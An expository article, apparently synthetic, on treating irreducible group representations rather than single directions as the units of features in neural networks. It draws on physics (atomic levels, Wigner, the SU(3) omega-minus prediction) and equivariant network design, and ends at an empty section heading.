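# Irreducible group representations as units of features in neural networks

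## Features as directions and features as irreducible representations

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers by studying its internals. The usual candidate for the unit in which a network stores and handles information is a single direction in the space of its internal states. Another candidate is an irreducible group representation, or irrep, which is a space that a symmetry acts on and that can't be split into smaller spaces preserved by the symmetry. The two views agree in many cases, but they differ when the information has a symmetry that no single direction can represent. The simplest such case is anything that goes round in a circle.

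### One direction per feature

Between layers, a neural network represents its input as a list of numbers called the activation vector. If the list has d numbers, each input is a point in a d-dimensional space, and each axis corresponds to one artificial neuron. Interpreting the vector one neuron at a time seldom works in language models, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. For example, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

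So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input, or a variable of the computation, that a network encodes in its activations, such as the language of a text or the running total in a sum. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode features linearly, and in its one-dimensional form it gives each concept one direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote this form as a sum. When features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is

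x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where each W is a fixed direction. The features may be complicated functions of the input; only the step from features to activations has to be linear. The classic example is arithmetic on word vectors, where king minus man plus woman lands near queen, as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Elhage and colleagues also gave a reason to expect directions: linear maps make up the great bulk of a network's computation, and a linear map can read a direction with a single row of weights.

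The hypothesis also makes features easy to measure and strengthen. One measures a feature by projecting the activation vector onto its direction, and strengthens it by adding more of that direction. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the success of both operations as support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have their own directions. They do not think the strong version, in which all concepts do, holds as a general law. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* takes a similar position, and argues that a long list of confirmed directions is weak evidence that everything else is a direction too.

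A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, but a language model plainly represents more than d features. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues produced it in toy networks that had five features but only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent most of the time, the network stored extra features at oblique angles. This caused interference, which does little harm if the features seldom occur together.

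A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this packing. It learns to write each activation vector h as Dz, where the columns of D are a large dictionary of directions and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients, ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) mention an autoencoder that resolved 13 million features. The method returns a list of directions whatever the underlying geometry, so if a network stores something as a circle in a plane, a standard sparse autoencoder can return only individual directions in that plane.

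Linear features need not be one-dimensional, though. In the same *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, concedes that the 2022 definition combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, meaning that they add up and scale with intensity. Olah considers linear behaviour the deeper claim. A feature could then fill a plane in which each ray from the origin has a fixed meaning and no ray is privileged. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models contain features of more than one dimension. Linearity itself does not favour lines over planes, since an invertible linear change of coordinates maps lines to lines and planes to planes, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*.

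That leaves open which subspaces to look for and how many dimensions each should have. Engels and colleagues use a statistical criterion. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it does not break down into lower-dimensional features that are independent of each other or that never occur together. Another approach is to use symmetry, as in group theory, where "irreducible" has a different meaning.

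### Groups and their representations

A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. For example, the twelve moves of a clock's hour hand form the cyclic group C₁₂. Moving the hand nine hours and then five has the same result as moving it two, and moving it seven hours undoes a move of five. Every group includes an identity, the transformation that does nothing. The order of the moves doesn't matter in C₁₂, but it does in many groups. Rotating a polygon and then reflecting it generally gives a different result from reflecting it and then rotating it.

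A group acts on a set when each group element moves the members of the set around, and a combination of two elements has the same effect as one move after the other. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, give the months as an example, with C₁₂ moving every month on by so many places. A group representation is an action by matrices. It assigns to each group element g an invertible matrix ρ(g), so that combining elements multiplies their matrices:

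ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h).

In machine learning, "representation" usually means a network's activations, while a group representation is the assignment of matrices to group elements, together with the space on which the matrices act.

An invariant subspace is one that every ρ(g) maps to itself. For example, the permutations of five objects can act on lists of five numbers by shuffling their entries. Lists with five equal entries form an invariant line, because shuffling equal numbers changes nothing. Lists whose entries add up to zero form a four-dimensional invariant subspace, because shuffling does not change a sum. The five-dimensional representation therefore splits into these two parts. The four-dimensional part, called the standard representation, is an irrep. It does not split further, because its only smaller invariant subspace contains just the zero vector.

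Maschke's theorem says that every representation of a finite group splits into irreps. In suitable coordinates, all the matrices ρ(g) are simultaneously block-diagonal, with one irrep per block. An irrep's multiplicity is the number of times it appears, and all its copies together form its isotypic block. The representation determines the isotypic blocks, but not how to divide a block into copies, just as a plane has no preferred pair of perpendicular axes.

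One can recognise an irrep in unfamiliar coordinates by its character, χ(g) = tr ρ(g), because the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, does not depend on the coordinates. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) use two properties of characters in *A Toy Model of Universality*, a study of small networks that learn to combine group elements. First, the character of a d-dimensional real representation reaches its maximum, d, only where ρ(g) is the identity matrix. Second, the characters of different irreps are orthogonal as functions on the group, so one can measure how much of each irrep a signal contains.

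One representation contains every irrep. Consider all functions that assign a number to each element of a group. They form a space with as many dimensions as the group has elements, and the group acts on it by shifting the functions along. This is the regular representation. Over the complex numbers an irrep of dimension d occurs in it d times, so the squares of the dimensions add up to the size of the group. The 120 permutations of five objects have seven irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and

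1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120.

The standard representation thus accounts for a block of 16 dimensions. The group Fourier transform splits a function f on the group into components, one for each block. The component for the irrep ρ is the sum of f(g)ρ(g)† over all g, where † marks the conjugate transpose. For a cyclic group, the transform reduces to the ordinary discrete Fourier transform. A network's embedding table stores one vector for each possible input symbol. If the symbols are group elements, each column of the table assigns a number to every element, so it is a function on the group, and one can use the transform to find which irreps it contains.

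The last definition is equivariance, the property that transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way. In symbols, a map F is equivariant if F(ρ(g)v) = σ(g)F(v), where ρ describes how the group acts on inputs and σ how it acts on outputs. A program that outlines the cat in a photograph is equivariant to shifts if moving the cat moves the outline by the same amount.

### Why symmetry singles out irreps

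The mathematical case for irreps as units rests on Schur's lemma: a linear map that commutes with the group cannot mix different irreps.

To prove this, let V and W be irreps on which each group element g acts by ρ(g) and σ(g) respectively, and let A be a linear equivariant map from V to W, so that Aρ(g) = σ(g)A for every g. If Av = 0, then Aρ(g)v = σ(g)Av = 0, so the vectors that A sends to zero form an invariant subspace of V. Since V is irreducible, this subspace is either all of V or only the zero vector. The outputs of A likewise form an invariant subspace of W, which is either all of W or only the zero vector. Hence A is either zero or invertible, and if it is invertible, V and W are the same irrep in different coordinates.

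An equivariant linear map has hardly any freedom within one irrep. *Why High-rank Neural Networks Generalize?* (2025) states the lemma in its other common form, for complex representations whose matrices preserve length: such a representation is irreducible exactly when only multiples of the identity commute with all of its matrices. The map can therefore stretch or shrink the whole irrep, but it cannot scale one direction more than another. The rule is slightly looser for real numbers, which networks use. If the group acts on a plane by rotations, a commuting map may also rotate the plane.

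In a linear layer that respects the symmetry, different irreps are therefore separate channels. A single line inside an irrep of more than one dimension is not a separate channel, because some group elements map it to a different line. The group alone determines the list of possible channels, so a researcher can write the list down before training a network, whereas the contents of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are known only after training.

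An equivariant map can mix several copies of the same irrep, so Schur's lemma guarantees that isotypic blocks stay separate, but single irreps are guaranteed to stay separate only where the multiplicity is one. A more serious limit is that the lemma covers only linear equivariant maps, while ordinary training does not impose equivariance and every useful network has nonlinear steps. The common ReLU step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each neuron separately and in general mixes irreps. Schur's lemma therefore makes irreps a reasonable guess about trained networks, but it does not show that the guess is right.

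### The twelve hours of a clock

We can check all of this by hand on the clock. A function on the clock is a list of twelve numbers, f(0) to f(11), one for each hour. These lists form a 12-dimensional space, the regular representation of C₁₂. Let T be the shift by one hour, (Tf)(h) = f(h − 1), with hours counted modulo 12. Every element of the group acts by repeating T, so a subspace is invariant if T maps it to itself.

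Two invariant lines are easy to find. T leaves a constant function as it was. The alternating function +1, −1, +1, … changes sign under T and so stays on its own line. The remaining ten dimensions form five planes. For k from 1 to 5, let cₖ(h) = cos(2πkh/12) and sₖ(h) = sin(2πkh/12), the waves that complete k cycles in one trip round the dial. The addition formulas for sine and cosine give

Tcₖ = cos(30k°) cₖ + sin(30k°) sₖ

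Tsₖ = −sin(30k°) cₖ + cos(30k°) sₖ

which is a rotation of the plane by 30k degrees. A rotation keeps a line in place only when its angle is a multiple of 180 degrees. Here the angles are 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, so no direction in any of the planes survives a shift by one hour, and each plane is an irrep. The count comes out right: 1 + 1 + 5 × 2 = 12. A sine and cosine pair of one frequency is a Fourier mode, and the Fourier modes are the irreps of a cyclic group, written in real numbers. Over the complex numbers each plane would split into two one-dimensional irreps, but activations are real, and there the plane is as far as one can go.

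| Irrep | Dimension | Effect of moving on one hour | Character of that move | Hours it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | none | 1 | all |
| alternating | 1 | change of sign | −1 | hours two apart |
| k = 1 | 2 | turn by 30° | √3 | none |
| k = 2 | 2 | turn by 60° | 1 | hours six apart |
| k = 3 | 2 | turn by 90° | 0 | hours four apart |
| k = 4 | 2 | turn by 120° | −1 | hours three apart |
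| k = 5 | 2 | turn by 150° | −√3 | none |

The last column matters for any network that has to tell the hours apart. In the k = 4 plane, the hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 all land on one point. These four hours form a subgroup, a smaller group inside C₁₂, and its translates {1, 4, 7, 10} and {2, 5, 8, 11} land on the other two points. The three sets are the subgroup's cosets, which are equal in size and together contain each hour exactly once. A network can therefore determine only an hour's coset from the k = 4 mode. The k = 1 and k = 5 modes are faithful irreps, meaning that they send all twelve hours to different points.

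The function that equals 1 at three o'clock and 0 at every other hour has a part in all seven irreps: the constant 1/12, the alternating function times −1/12, and in each plane an arrow of length 1/6 at an angle of 90k degrees from cₖ. Moving the 1 to four o'clock flips the sign of the alternating part and turns each arrow by a further 30k degrees. The lengths stay the same because they describe the function's shape, while the signs and angles give its position on the dial.

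Suppose a network represents the hour as a point on a circle in the k = 1 plane. Counting c₁ and s₁ as two features, one per direction, depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Turning both axes by 17 degrees gives a pair that works equally well, and advancing by an hour mixes the two members of either pair. Chughtai and colleagues make a similar point about their networks: treating sine and cosine as separate objects adds complexity that goes away once both are entries of one matrix. Giving each hour its own direction would instead produce twelve features, but neighbouring directions would be only 30 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.87, far from the near-orthogonality that superposition relies on. If the irrep is the unit, the hour is one feature whose value is an angle, and the same matrix advances it by an hour from any starting time. Directions are still useful for testing whether it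 is three o'clock, which is done by projecting onto the direction for three.

### Three claims

The proposal that irreps are the units of features combines three claims, and evidence for the weakest can easily be mistaken for evidence for the strongest.

The descriptive claim is that where data or a task has a group symmetry, the activations split into subspaces that match irreps. Storan and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. If a group of transformations leaves the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words unchanged, the vectors consist of entries of the group's irrep matrices. Schur's lemma explains why symmetry alone may produce such structure. Suppose a network has one vector for each hour, and the similarity of two vectors depends only on how far apart the hours are. The 12-by-12 table of similarities then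 commutes with T, so it cannot mix different irreps, and its principal components fall into Fourier modes unless different modes have equal strength. A plot of these components will show circles whether or not any later layer uses them.

The computational claim is that the network uses the group's action on those subspaces to compute its answer. Plots cannot establish this, so testing it requires interventions such as ablation, which removes part of a network's weights or activations to see whether its behaviour depends on that part. Chughtai and colleagues defend the computational claim for networks that learn to combine group elements. They say that "features" in this setting correspond to irreps, and that the Fourier modes earlier work found in modular addition (clock arithmetic) are better thought of as irreps of a cyclic group. They add in a footnote that defining a feature in a satisfying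 way is "surprisingly hard". The difficulty is mildest in their setting, because the task is defined by a group whose irreps are known.

The general claim is that irreps, rather than single directions, are the right default unit for features of every kind. For a two-way contrast such as singular and plural, the natural group has two elements, "leave alone" and "swap". All its irreps are one-dimensional, and the difference between the singular and plural vectors spans one of them. The one-dimensional form of the linear representation hypothesis is therefore the special case in which the symmetry is very small. Some features have no obvious symmetry. Anthropic's autoencoders found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and it is hard to name a group of transformations that acts on the bridge and its alternatives. If the only transformation is the identity, every line in the space is an irrep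 and the whole space is one isotypic block, so the theory gives no basis for choosing one line over another. The general claim therefore holds only if most features come with a group and networks respect it.

Published support for a claim this broad consists of hopes and definitions. Chughtai and colleagues hope that a "periodic table" of universal features may exist for real tasks, like the one the irreps provide for their task, but they did not test larger models on practical problems. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a more cautious proposal, which keeps the dictionary of directions but amends the linear representation hypothesis for symmetric data, so that transforming an input leaves the coefficients unchanged and changes the directions predictably. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) starts from symmetries that divide into independent factors,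 such as changes of position and colour, and calls a representation disentangled if each factor acts on its own subspace. That subspace can have several dimensions but need not be an irrep, and an irrep on which both factors act does not meet the definition.

The earliest and most sweeping of these statements is in *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups* (Cohen and Welling, 2014). To define precisely what it means to "disentangle" the factors behind an image, Cohen and Welling used what they call Weyl's principle, that the elementary components of a system are the irreps of its symmetry group. The principle came from physics, where physicists use it to distinguish a system's elementary particles from measured values that have no physical significance of their own. Cohen and Welling's model covered only commutative groups, such as the rotations of an image.

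## How physics uses irreducible representations to classify particles and energy levels

The principle that Cohen and Welling took from physics grew out of the study of atoms. An atom can have only certain energies, called energy levels, and several distinct states often share one level. When a symmetry turns these states into one another, physicists treat them as a single object, and they do the same with particles related by a symmetry. In 1962 physicists used this approach to predict an unknown particle, whose measured mass was within half a per cent of the predicted value.

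### Energy levels and selection rules

Quantum mechanics describes a state by a vector ψ and a measurable quantity, such as energy, by a linear operator. A state has the definite energy E if Hψ = Eψ, where H is the energy operator. An isolated atom has no preferred direction, so turning it cannot change its energy. If O(R) is the operator by which a rotation R acts on states, then O(R) commutes with H, and

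H O(R)ψ = O(R) Hψ = E O(R)ψ.

The turned state therefore has the same energy as the original. All the states of one level form an invariant subspace, and rotations act on it by matrices, so the level carries a group representation. The physicist Eugene Wigner recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1979) that theorists recognised as early as 1927 how useful these matrices were for explaining atomic spectra, the sets of wavelengths that atoms emit and absorb.

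An electron's motion around a nucleus involves one irrep of the rotation group for each l = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The irrep has dimension 2l + 1, where l measures the electron's orbital angular momentum. A level with l = 1, which physicists call a p level, has three states, which can be chosen to point along the three axes of space and are then called pₓ, p_y and p_z. Turning the atom by 30 degrees about the z axis changes pₓ into cos(30°) pₓ + sin(30°) p_y, just as advancing by an hour mixed the two waves of a clock plane. By Schur's lemma, all three states must have the same energy. A magnetic field along one axis breaks the symmetry and splits the level into 2l + 1 slightly different energies (leaving the electron's spin aside), so experimenters can find the dimension of the irrep by counting these energies.

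Irreps also limit which changes of state can occur. In the most common process by which an atom emits light, the operator that links the initial state to the final one transforms like an arrow in space, which makes it an l = 1 object. When it acts on an l = 0 state, it produces only l = 1 states. Wigner proved in *On Unitary Representations of the Inhomogeneous Lorentz Group* (1939) that states from different irreps are orthogonal if the group preserves the scalar product. The states produced therefore have no overlap with any l = 0 state, so the atom cannot pass from one l = 0 level to another by this process. Physicists call such a restriction a selection rule. Deriving it requires only the irreps of the two states and the operator.

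### One electron, two spin components

An electron also has spin, an angular momentum of its own. A measurement of spin along any axis gives one of two results, "up" or "down", and every spin state is a combination of the two. Turning an electron by an angle θ about a horizontal axis changes "up" into

cos(θ/2) up + sin(θ/2) down,

so a half-turn changes "up" into "down" completely. Anyone who counted up-electrons and down-electrons as two kinds of particle would find that tilting the apparatus converted one kind into the other. The two components make up a two-dimensional irrep, and physicists count one particle. There is a small complication, since a full turn of 360 degrees multiplies the state by −1. The matrices therefore follow the multiplication rule only up to a sign. An overall sign has no effect on any measurement, and Wigner's definition of a representation allowed for it.

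Wigner's 1939 paper applied this reasoning to all the symmetries of special relativity, which include rotations, shifts in space and time, and changes to a uniformly moving point of view. Observers who differ by such a transformation must agree on the probability that a system in one state will be found in another. Wigner showed that each transformation therefore acts on states by a linear operator. A system that does not divide into independent parts under these operators is an irrep, and the elementary particles are the most useful examples.

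Observers moving relative to each other measure different energies and momenta for the same particle, but they agree on the energy squared minus the momentum squared, which in suitable units is the mass squared. Every state in one irrep therefore has the same mass. A particle with mass is at rest for some observer. The transformations that leave it at rest are the rotations, and they act on its states at rest by one of their own irreps. This irrep has dimension 2j + 1, where j is the spin and can be 0, 1/2, 1, 3/2 and so on. Wigner proved that mass and spin together determine the whole irrep. An electron has j = 1/2, which gives the two components. Its full irrep is infinite-dimensional because it also contains every possible momentum.

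Massless particles are never at rest, and Wigner found that their irreps have a different label. Two of these irreps correspond to Maxwell's equations for light. Wigner also found a family of irreps that would describe particles with "continuous spin", but no known particle belongs to it. The symmetry group thus determines which particles are possible, and only experiment can show which exist.

### The missing tenth baryon

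In the early 1960s, particle physicists applied irreps to a symmetry group that they had guessed, which was much less well established than the symmetries of space and time. Accelerators had produced many new particles that interact through the strong force, which also binds atomic nuclei. In 1961 Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman independently proposed that these particles fall into irreps of SU(3), the group of three-by-three unitary matrices with determinant 1. Here the group acts on the kind of particle, or "flavour", rather than position. Under this proposal, baryons, the family that includes the proton and the neutron, would come in sets of eight and ten.

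*An introduction to the quark model* (2012) summarizes the evidence for the set of ten, the decuplet. Physicists knew of nine light baryons with spin 3/2: four called Δ, three called Σ* and two called Ξ*. These three kinds differ in strangeness, a whole number that the strong force conserves. The older masses below come from Barnes, Connolly and colleagues (1964), *Observation of a Hyperon with Strangeness Minus Three*, which reported the discovery of the tenth. Masses are in MeV; the proton's mass is 938 MeV.

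| Baryon | Members | Strangeness | Mass in 1964 | Mass today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | 4 | 0 | 1238 | 1232 |
| Σ* | 3 | −1 | 1385 | 1383.7 |
| Ξ* | 2 | −2 | 1532 | 1531.8 |
| Ω⁻ | 1 | −3 | about 1680 predicted, 1686 ± 12 measured | 1672.45 |

Both steps between the known masses were 147 MeV, and one more step from 1532 leads to 1679. SU(3) gives a reason to expect equal steps. If the symmetry were exact, all ten members would have the same mass, like the states of one atomic level. They plainly do not, so something breaks the symmetry. Gell-Mann and Susumu Okubo assumed that the part of the energy responsible transforms in a simple way, as one member of an eight-dimensional irrep. The resulting formula, as *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) writes it, is

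M = a₁ + a₂Y + a₃(I(I + 1) − Y²/4).

Y is the strangeness plus one, and each row of the table has 2I + 1 members. The constants have to come from experiment. Within the decuplet, I equals 1 + Y/2. Substituting this cancels the squared terms and leaves 2 + 3Y/2 in the bracket, so the mass changes by the same amount at each step. Two masses then determine the line, a third tests it, and the fourth is a prediction. For a set of eight, the terms stay separate, so there are three constants for four masses, which leaves one relation to check. Gell-Mann made this comparison in *1962 International Conference at Geneva and the birth of quarks*, a recorded recollection of the meeting where the Ξ* masses were reported and revealed the equal steps. Gell-Mann went to the blackboard to announce the missing particle and, in the excitement, first gave it the wrong charge.

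The corrected prediction was that the particle, the omega-minus, would have a charge of −1, a strangeness of −3, a spin of 3/2 and no partners of nearly equal mass. It would also live long enough to be visible. As Samios (1994) explains in *Baryon Spectroscopy and the Omega Minus*, the strong force could turn it only into particles with a combined mass of about 1815 MeV, more than its own mass, so it would have to decay through the much slower weak force, after travelling a few centimetres.

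The prediction could have failed. *Yuval Ne'eman and How He Influenced My Life and Career* (2009) recalls that nobody could be sure that SU(3) or any other group was right, and that some physicists expected other effects to shift the mass drastically. Samios, who worked on the experiment, mentions rival groups and an unsettled measurement that could have ruled out the set of eight. The team at Brookhaven National Laboratory took about 100,000 photographs of particle tracks in liquid hydrogen. Barnes and colleagues announced the discovery based on one photograph, in which the charge, strangeness and mass all matched the prediction.

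*Ω Baryons* (Takahashi, 2026), written for the Particle Data Group, lists the current mass as 1672.45 ± 0.29 MeV, so the prediction of 1680 was too high by 0.45 per cent. That percentage somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because all ten members share most of their mass and the formula was needed only for the differences. The error is about 5 per cent of the 147 MeV step. The steps are also only approximately equal. The masses are 1232 MeV for the Δ (Takahashi, 2026), 1383.7 for the neutral Σ* (Navas, 2025) and 1531.8 for the neutral Ξ* (Takahashi, 2026), which makes the three steps up to the Ω about 152, 148 and 141 MeV.

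Samios calls SU(3) "badly broken", but its irreps organised the particles correctly. *Baryon spectroscopy* (2009) gives the modern explanation. Baryons consist of quarks, the force between quarks does not depend on their flavour, and the three lightest flavours have roughly similar masses on the relevant scale. The symmetry is therefore approximate, and departures from it follow a pattern. Quarks also explain why some irreps are absent, such as the 27-dimensional irrep of SU(3), for which experimenters looked for particles and found none. Three quarks with three possible flavours each give 27 combinations, but these split into irreps of dimension 1, 8, 8 and 10 instead of forming the 27-dimensional irrep.

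Another selection rule is that the weak force changes strangeness by one unit at a time. The omega-minus can therefore decay into a Λ and a negative kaon, which have a total strangeness of −2, and 68 per cent of its decays take this form. Decay into a Λ and a pion would need a change of two units, and Takahashi puts the share of such decays at less than three in a million.

### Levels that carry the same irrep

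An irrep is not always enough to identify an energy level. Hydrogen's 2p level has an energy of −3.4 electronvolts, and its 3p level has an energy of −1.5 electronvolts. Both have l = 1, and rotations act on both by the same three-by-three matrices, so no test that uses rotations alone can tell them apart.

The 2p and 3p levels together fill a six-dimensional isotypic block. Rotational symmetry alone does not determine how to split this block into two copies of the p irrep, because adding a fixed multiple of each 3p state to the 2p state with the same orientation gives another copy. The energy operator does determine the split, because the 2p states have energy −3.4 eV and the 3p states have energy −1.5 eV. Physicists therefore label a level by its energy as well as its irrep. Particles also need labels beyond the irrep. The electron and its antiparticle, the positron, have the same mass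 and spin and therefore the same irrep in Wigner's scheme, so physicists distinguish them by their opposite charges.

Hydrogen also shows that how states divide into irreps depends on the choice of group. Rotations never mix the single 2s state with the three 2p states, so the two sets are separate irreps of the rotation group. In the simplest treatment of the atom, however, all four states have the same energy, because inverse-square forces have a special, larger symmetry group under which the four states form one irrep.

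### Conditions that a trained network may lack

Physicists can treat an irrep as one object because they know the group, it acts linearly on states, and the dynamics is symmetric under it. All three conditions hold for the rotations of an isolated atom. The flavour group began as a guess, and the dynamics is only roughly symmetric under it, but the guess led to a prediction that could have failed.

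If a researcher trains a network on a task defined by a group, such as clock arithmetic, the group is known. For a network trained on ordinary text, a researcher has to propose a group, much as Gell-Mann and Ne'eman did for particles. A comparable test would be to predict one word's activation vector from those of the other words in its family, then compare the prediction with the actual vector.

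Quantum mechanics takes it as a basic principle that symmetry groups act linearly, though Wigner noted in 1939 that the theory might one day need nonlinear corrections. Neural networks have no such principle, and finding a linear action in one may mean little. If a network's vectors for twelve symbols are linearly independent, every permutation of the symbols extends to a linear map, so any group of permutations acts linearly. A linear action is informative when the vectors span fewer than twelve dimensions. For example, if the vectors for the twelve hours of a clock are evenly spaced on a circle in a plane, only the rotations and reflections of the clock face extend to linear maps.

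The hardest condition to take for granted is that the later layers respect the group. A ReLU layer has a preferred basis, the axes of its neurons. It commutes with swapping two neurons, but not with rotating the plane of their two axes by 30 degrees. Similarly, the neighbours of an atom in a cubic crystal single out three axes. The five states of an l = 2 level form one irrep of the full rotation group, but in the crystal they split into a set of two and a set of three.

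Networks with a preferred basis can still compute with irreps. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks use ReLU neurons to multiply irrep matrices, and that each network uses only some of the available irreps, with the selection varying between training runs. Such networks respect the group as a result of training, so researchers have to check each time that they do, and there is no general counterpart of energy to separate repeated irreps. A designer can instead guarantee that a network respects a chosen group by building it only from equivariant layers.

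## Networks that respect rotation by design, and image networks that learn it

Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms with it. Designers of networks for chemistry know this in advance, so many use only equivariant layers and choose irreps as the network's units. Ordinary image classifiers have no such constraint, but some learn sets of neurons that are rotated copies of one another, and each set also splits into irreps. The nonlinear steps between the linear layers mostly determine whether the copies or the irreps are the more convenient basis.

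### Layers as lists of irreps

Rotations in three dimensions have one irrep of dimension 2l + 1 for each degree l = 0, 1, 2 and so on. These same irreps classify an atom's energy levels. A charge is a scalar (l = 0), which rotation does not change. A force is a vector (l = 1). A degree-two tensor (l = 2) has five numbers and can describe how a cloud of charge stretches along some axes and flattens along others.

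*Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) calls irreps a natural data type for equivariant networks, and software uses them that way. *Irreducible representations*, a beginner's guide to the equivariant-network library e3nn, declares a layer with the line "7x0e + 3x0o + 5x1o + 5x2o". The digit before each x is the number of copies, and the digit after it is l. The letter shows whether the quantity keeps its sign (e, for even) or changes it (o, for odd) when every point moves to the opposite side of the origin. The line specifies how the layer's 50 numbers change when the input rotates, not their values.

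A smaller example, ignoring the sign rule, is a layer with 8 scalars, 4 vectors and 2 degree-two tensors. It holds 8 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 30 numbers, so an unrestricted linear layer from this type to itself has 30 × 30 = 900 weights. If the layer is equivariant, Schur's lemma removes most of them. Scalars, vectors and tensors cannot mix, and each new vector is a weighted sum of the four old vectors, with the same weight applied to the x, y and z components of an old vector. The vectors therefore need 4 × 4 = 16 weights, the scalars 8 × 8 = 64 and the tensors 2 × 2 = 4, which makes 84 in total.

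Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, describe the equivalent for flat images. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so it already respects shifts. To make it respect rotations too, a designer declares the features at each position as a list of group representations. Brightness is a scalar. The direction of motion in a video frame is a vector, so turning the frame moves the arrow to a new place and also turns the arrow. A filter k that takes features of one type to features of another must then satisfy

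k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g)⁻¹

for every rotation g and every position x relative to the filter's centre. Weiler and Cesa split both types into irreps, which reduces the equation to a separate condition for each pair of irreps. The solutions are waves around the centre of the filter. For example, a filter from scalars to vectors goes through exactly one cycle per circuit, like a filter that measures the gradient of brightness.

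### Multiplying two vectors

Equivariant linear layers never pass information from vectors to scalars, so a network that predicts an energy from the directions between atoms needs another operation. Many molecular networks multiply features together. Two vectors u and v give nine products uᵢvⱼ, which form the 3-by-3 matrix uvᵀ. A rotation R turns a matrix A of this kind into RARᵀ. Esteves (2020), in *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks*, uses this kind of action to illustrate a group representation that splits, since it maps antisymmetric matrices to antisymmetric matrices. The full split is

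uvᵀ = (u·v/3) I + ½(uvᵀ − vuᵀ) + S,

where I is the identity matrix and S is a symmetric matrix whose diagonal entries add up to zero. The dot product u·v is one number that rotation does not change, so it is a scalar. The antisymmetric part has three independent entries, which are half the components of the cross product u × v, and they turn like a vector. A symmetric 3-by-3 matrix has six independent entries, and the condition on the diagonal removes one, so S has five and is a degree-two tensor. The nine products thus split as 9 = 1 + 3 + 5.

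For example, if u = (1, 0, 0) and v = (1, 1, 0), the dot product is 1 and the cross product is (0, 0, 1). The matrix S has 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3 on its diagonal and ½ in its xy and yx entries.

Multiplying features of degrees l₁ and l₂ gives one feature of each degree from |l₁ − l₂| to l₁ + l₂. This restriction on degrees is a selection rule like those that govern atomic spectra. The multiplication uses fixed numbers called Clebsch–Gordan coefficients, which physicists worked out for combining angular momenta. The network learns only how strongly each product contributes.

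### ReLU, gates and norms

Multiplication is nonlinear, but most networks rely on simpler nonlinear steps such as ReLU. Applying ReLU to each component of a vector breaks equivariance. Gibson, Tubbenhauer and Williamson (2024), in *Equivariant neural networks and piecewise linear representation theory*, give the example of rotating the plane by 120 degrees. ReLU leaves the vector (1, 0) unchanged, and the rotation then takes it to (−0.5, 0.87). Rotating first gives (−0.5, 0.87), and ReLU then replaces the negative entry with zero, giving (0, 0.87).

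Choosing different axes would not help. Gibson and colleagues prove that, for a finite group, ReLU is equivariant in some basis only if the group representation is equivalent to a permutation representation, in which the group shuffles the coordinates. ReLU leaves a vector unchanged exactly when none of its coordinates is negative, and these vectors fill a cone whose edges lie along the coordinate axes. If ReLU commutes with the group, every group element must map this cone to itself, so it can only permute and stretch the edges. Rescaling the axes removes the stretching and leaves a permutation. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) had already found that ReLU networks in which every layer is equivariant must permute and rescale their coordinates in this way.

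The proof also covers other piecewise linear activation functions, except odd ones, for which f(−x) = −f(x), because these commute with sign changes as well as permutations. Because of this restriction, *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025), a study of how equivariant networks train, considers only permutation representations.

The limit is stricter for the full group of rotations. A very small turn cannot swap two axes, so a group that contains turns of every size cannot shuffle a finite list of axes at all. In *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations*, Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024) prove that a rotation-equivariant network with pointwise activations can only be invariant, which means it can hold scalars but not directions.

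Networks built from irreps therefore use nonlinear steps that act on a whole irrep at once. A norm nonlinearity changes a feature's length and keeps its direction. For example, one version subtracts 2 from the length and sets negative results to zero, so (3, 4), with length 5, becomes (1.8, 2.4), with length 3. A gate multiplies the whole feature by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from a scalar. Rotations preserve lengths and scalars, so both operations commute with rotations.

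Neither operation can change an arrow's direction. *Unified Fourier-based Kernel and Nonlinearity Design for Equivariant Networks on Homogeneous Spaces* (Xu, Lei and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a limit on what such networks can express. Their method instead converts the features into a function on the group, applies an ordinary activation function to each value and converts the result back.

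Unlike linear layers, gates also separate repeated copies of the same irrep. In the 30-number layer above, gates scale each of the four vectors by its own factor. This singles out these four vectors rather than mixtures of them, much as energy distinguishes hydrogen's 2p states from its 3p states.

### Irrep features against regular features

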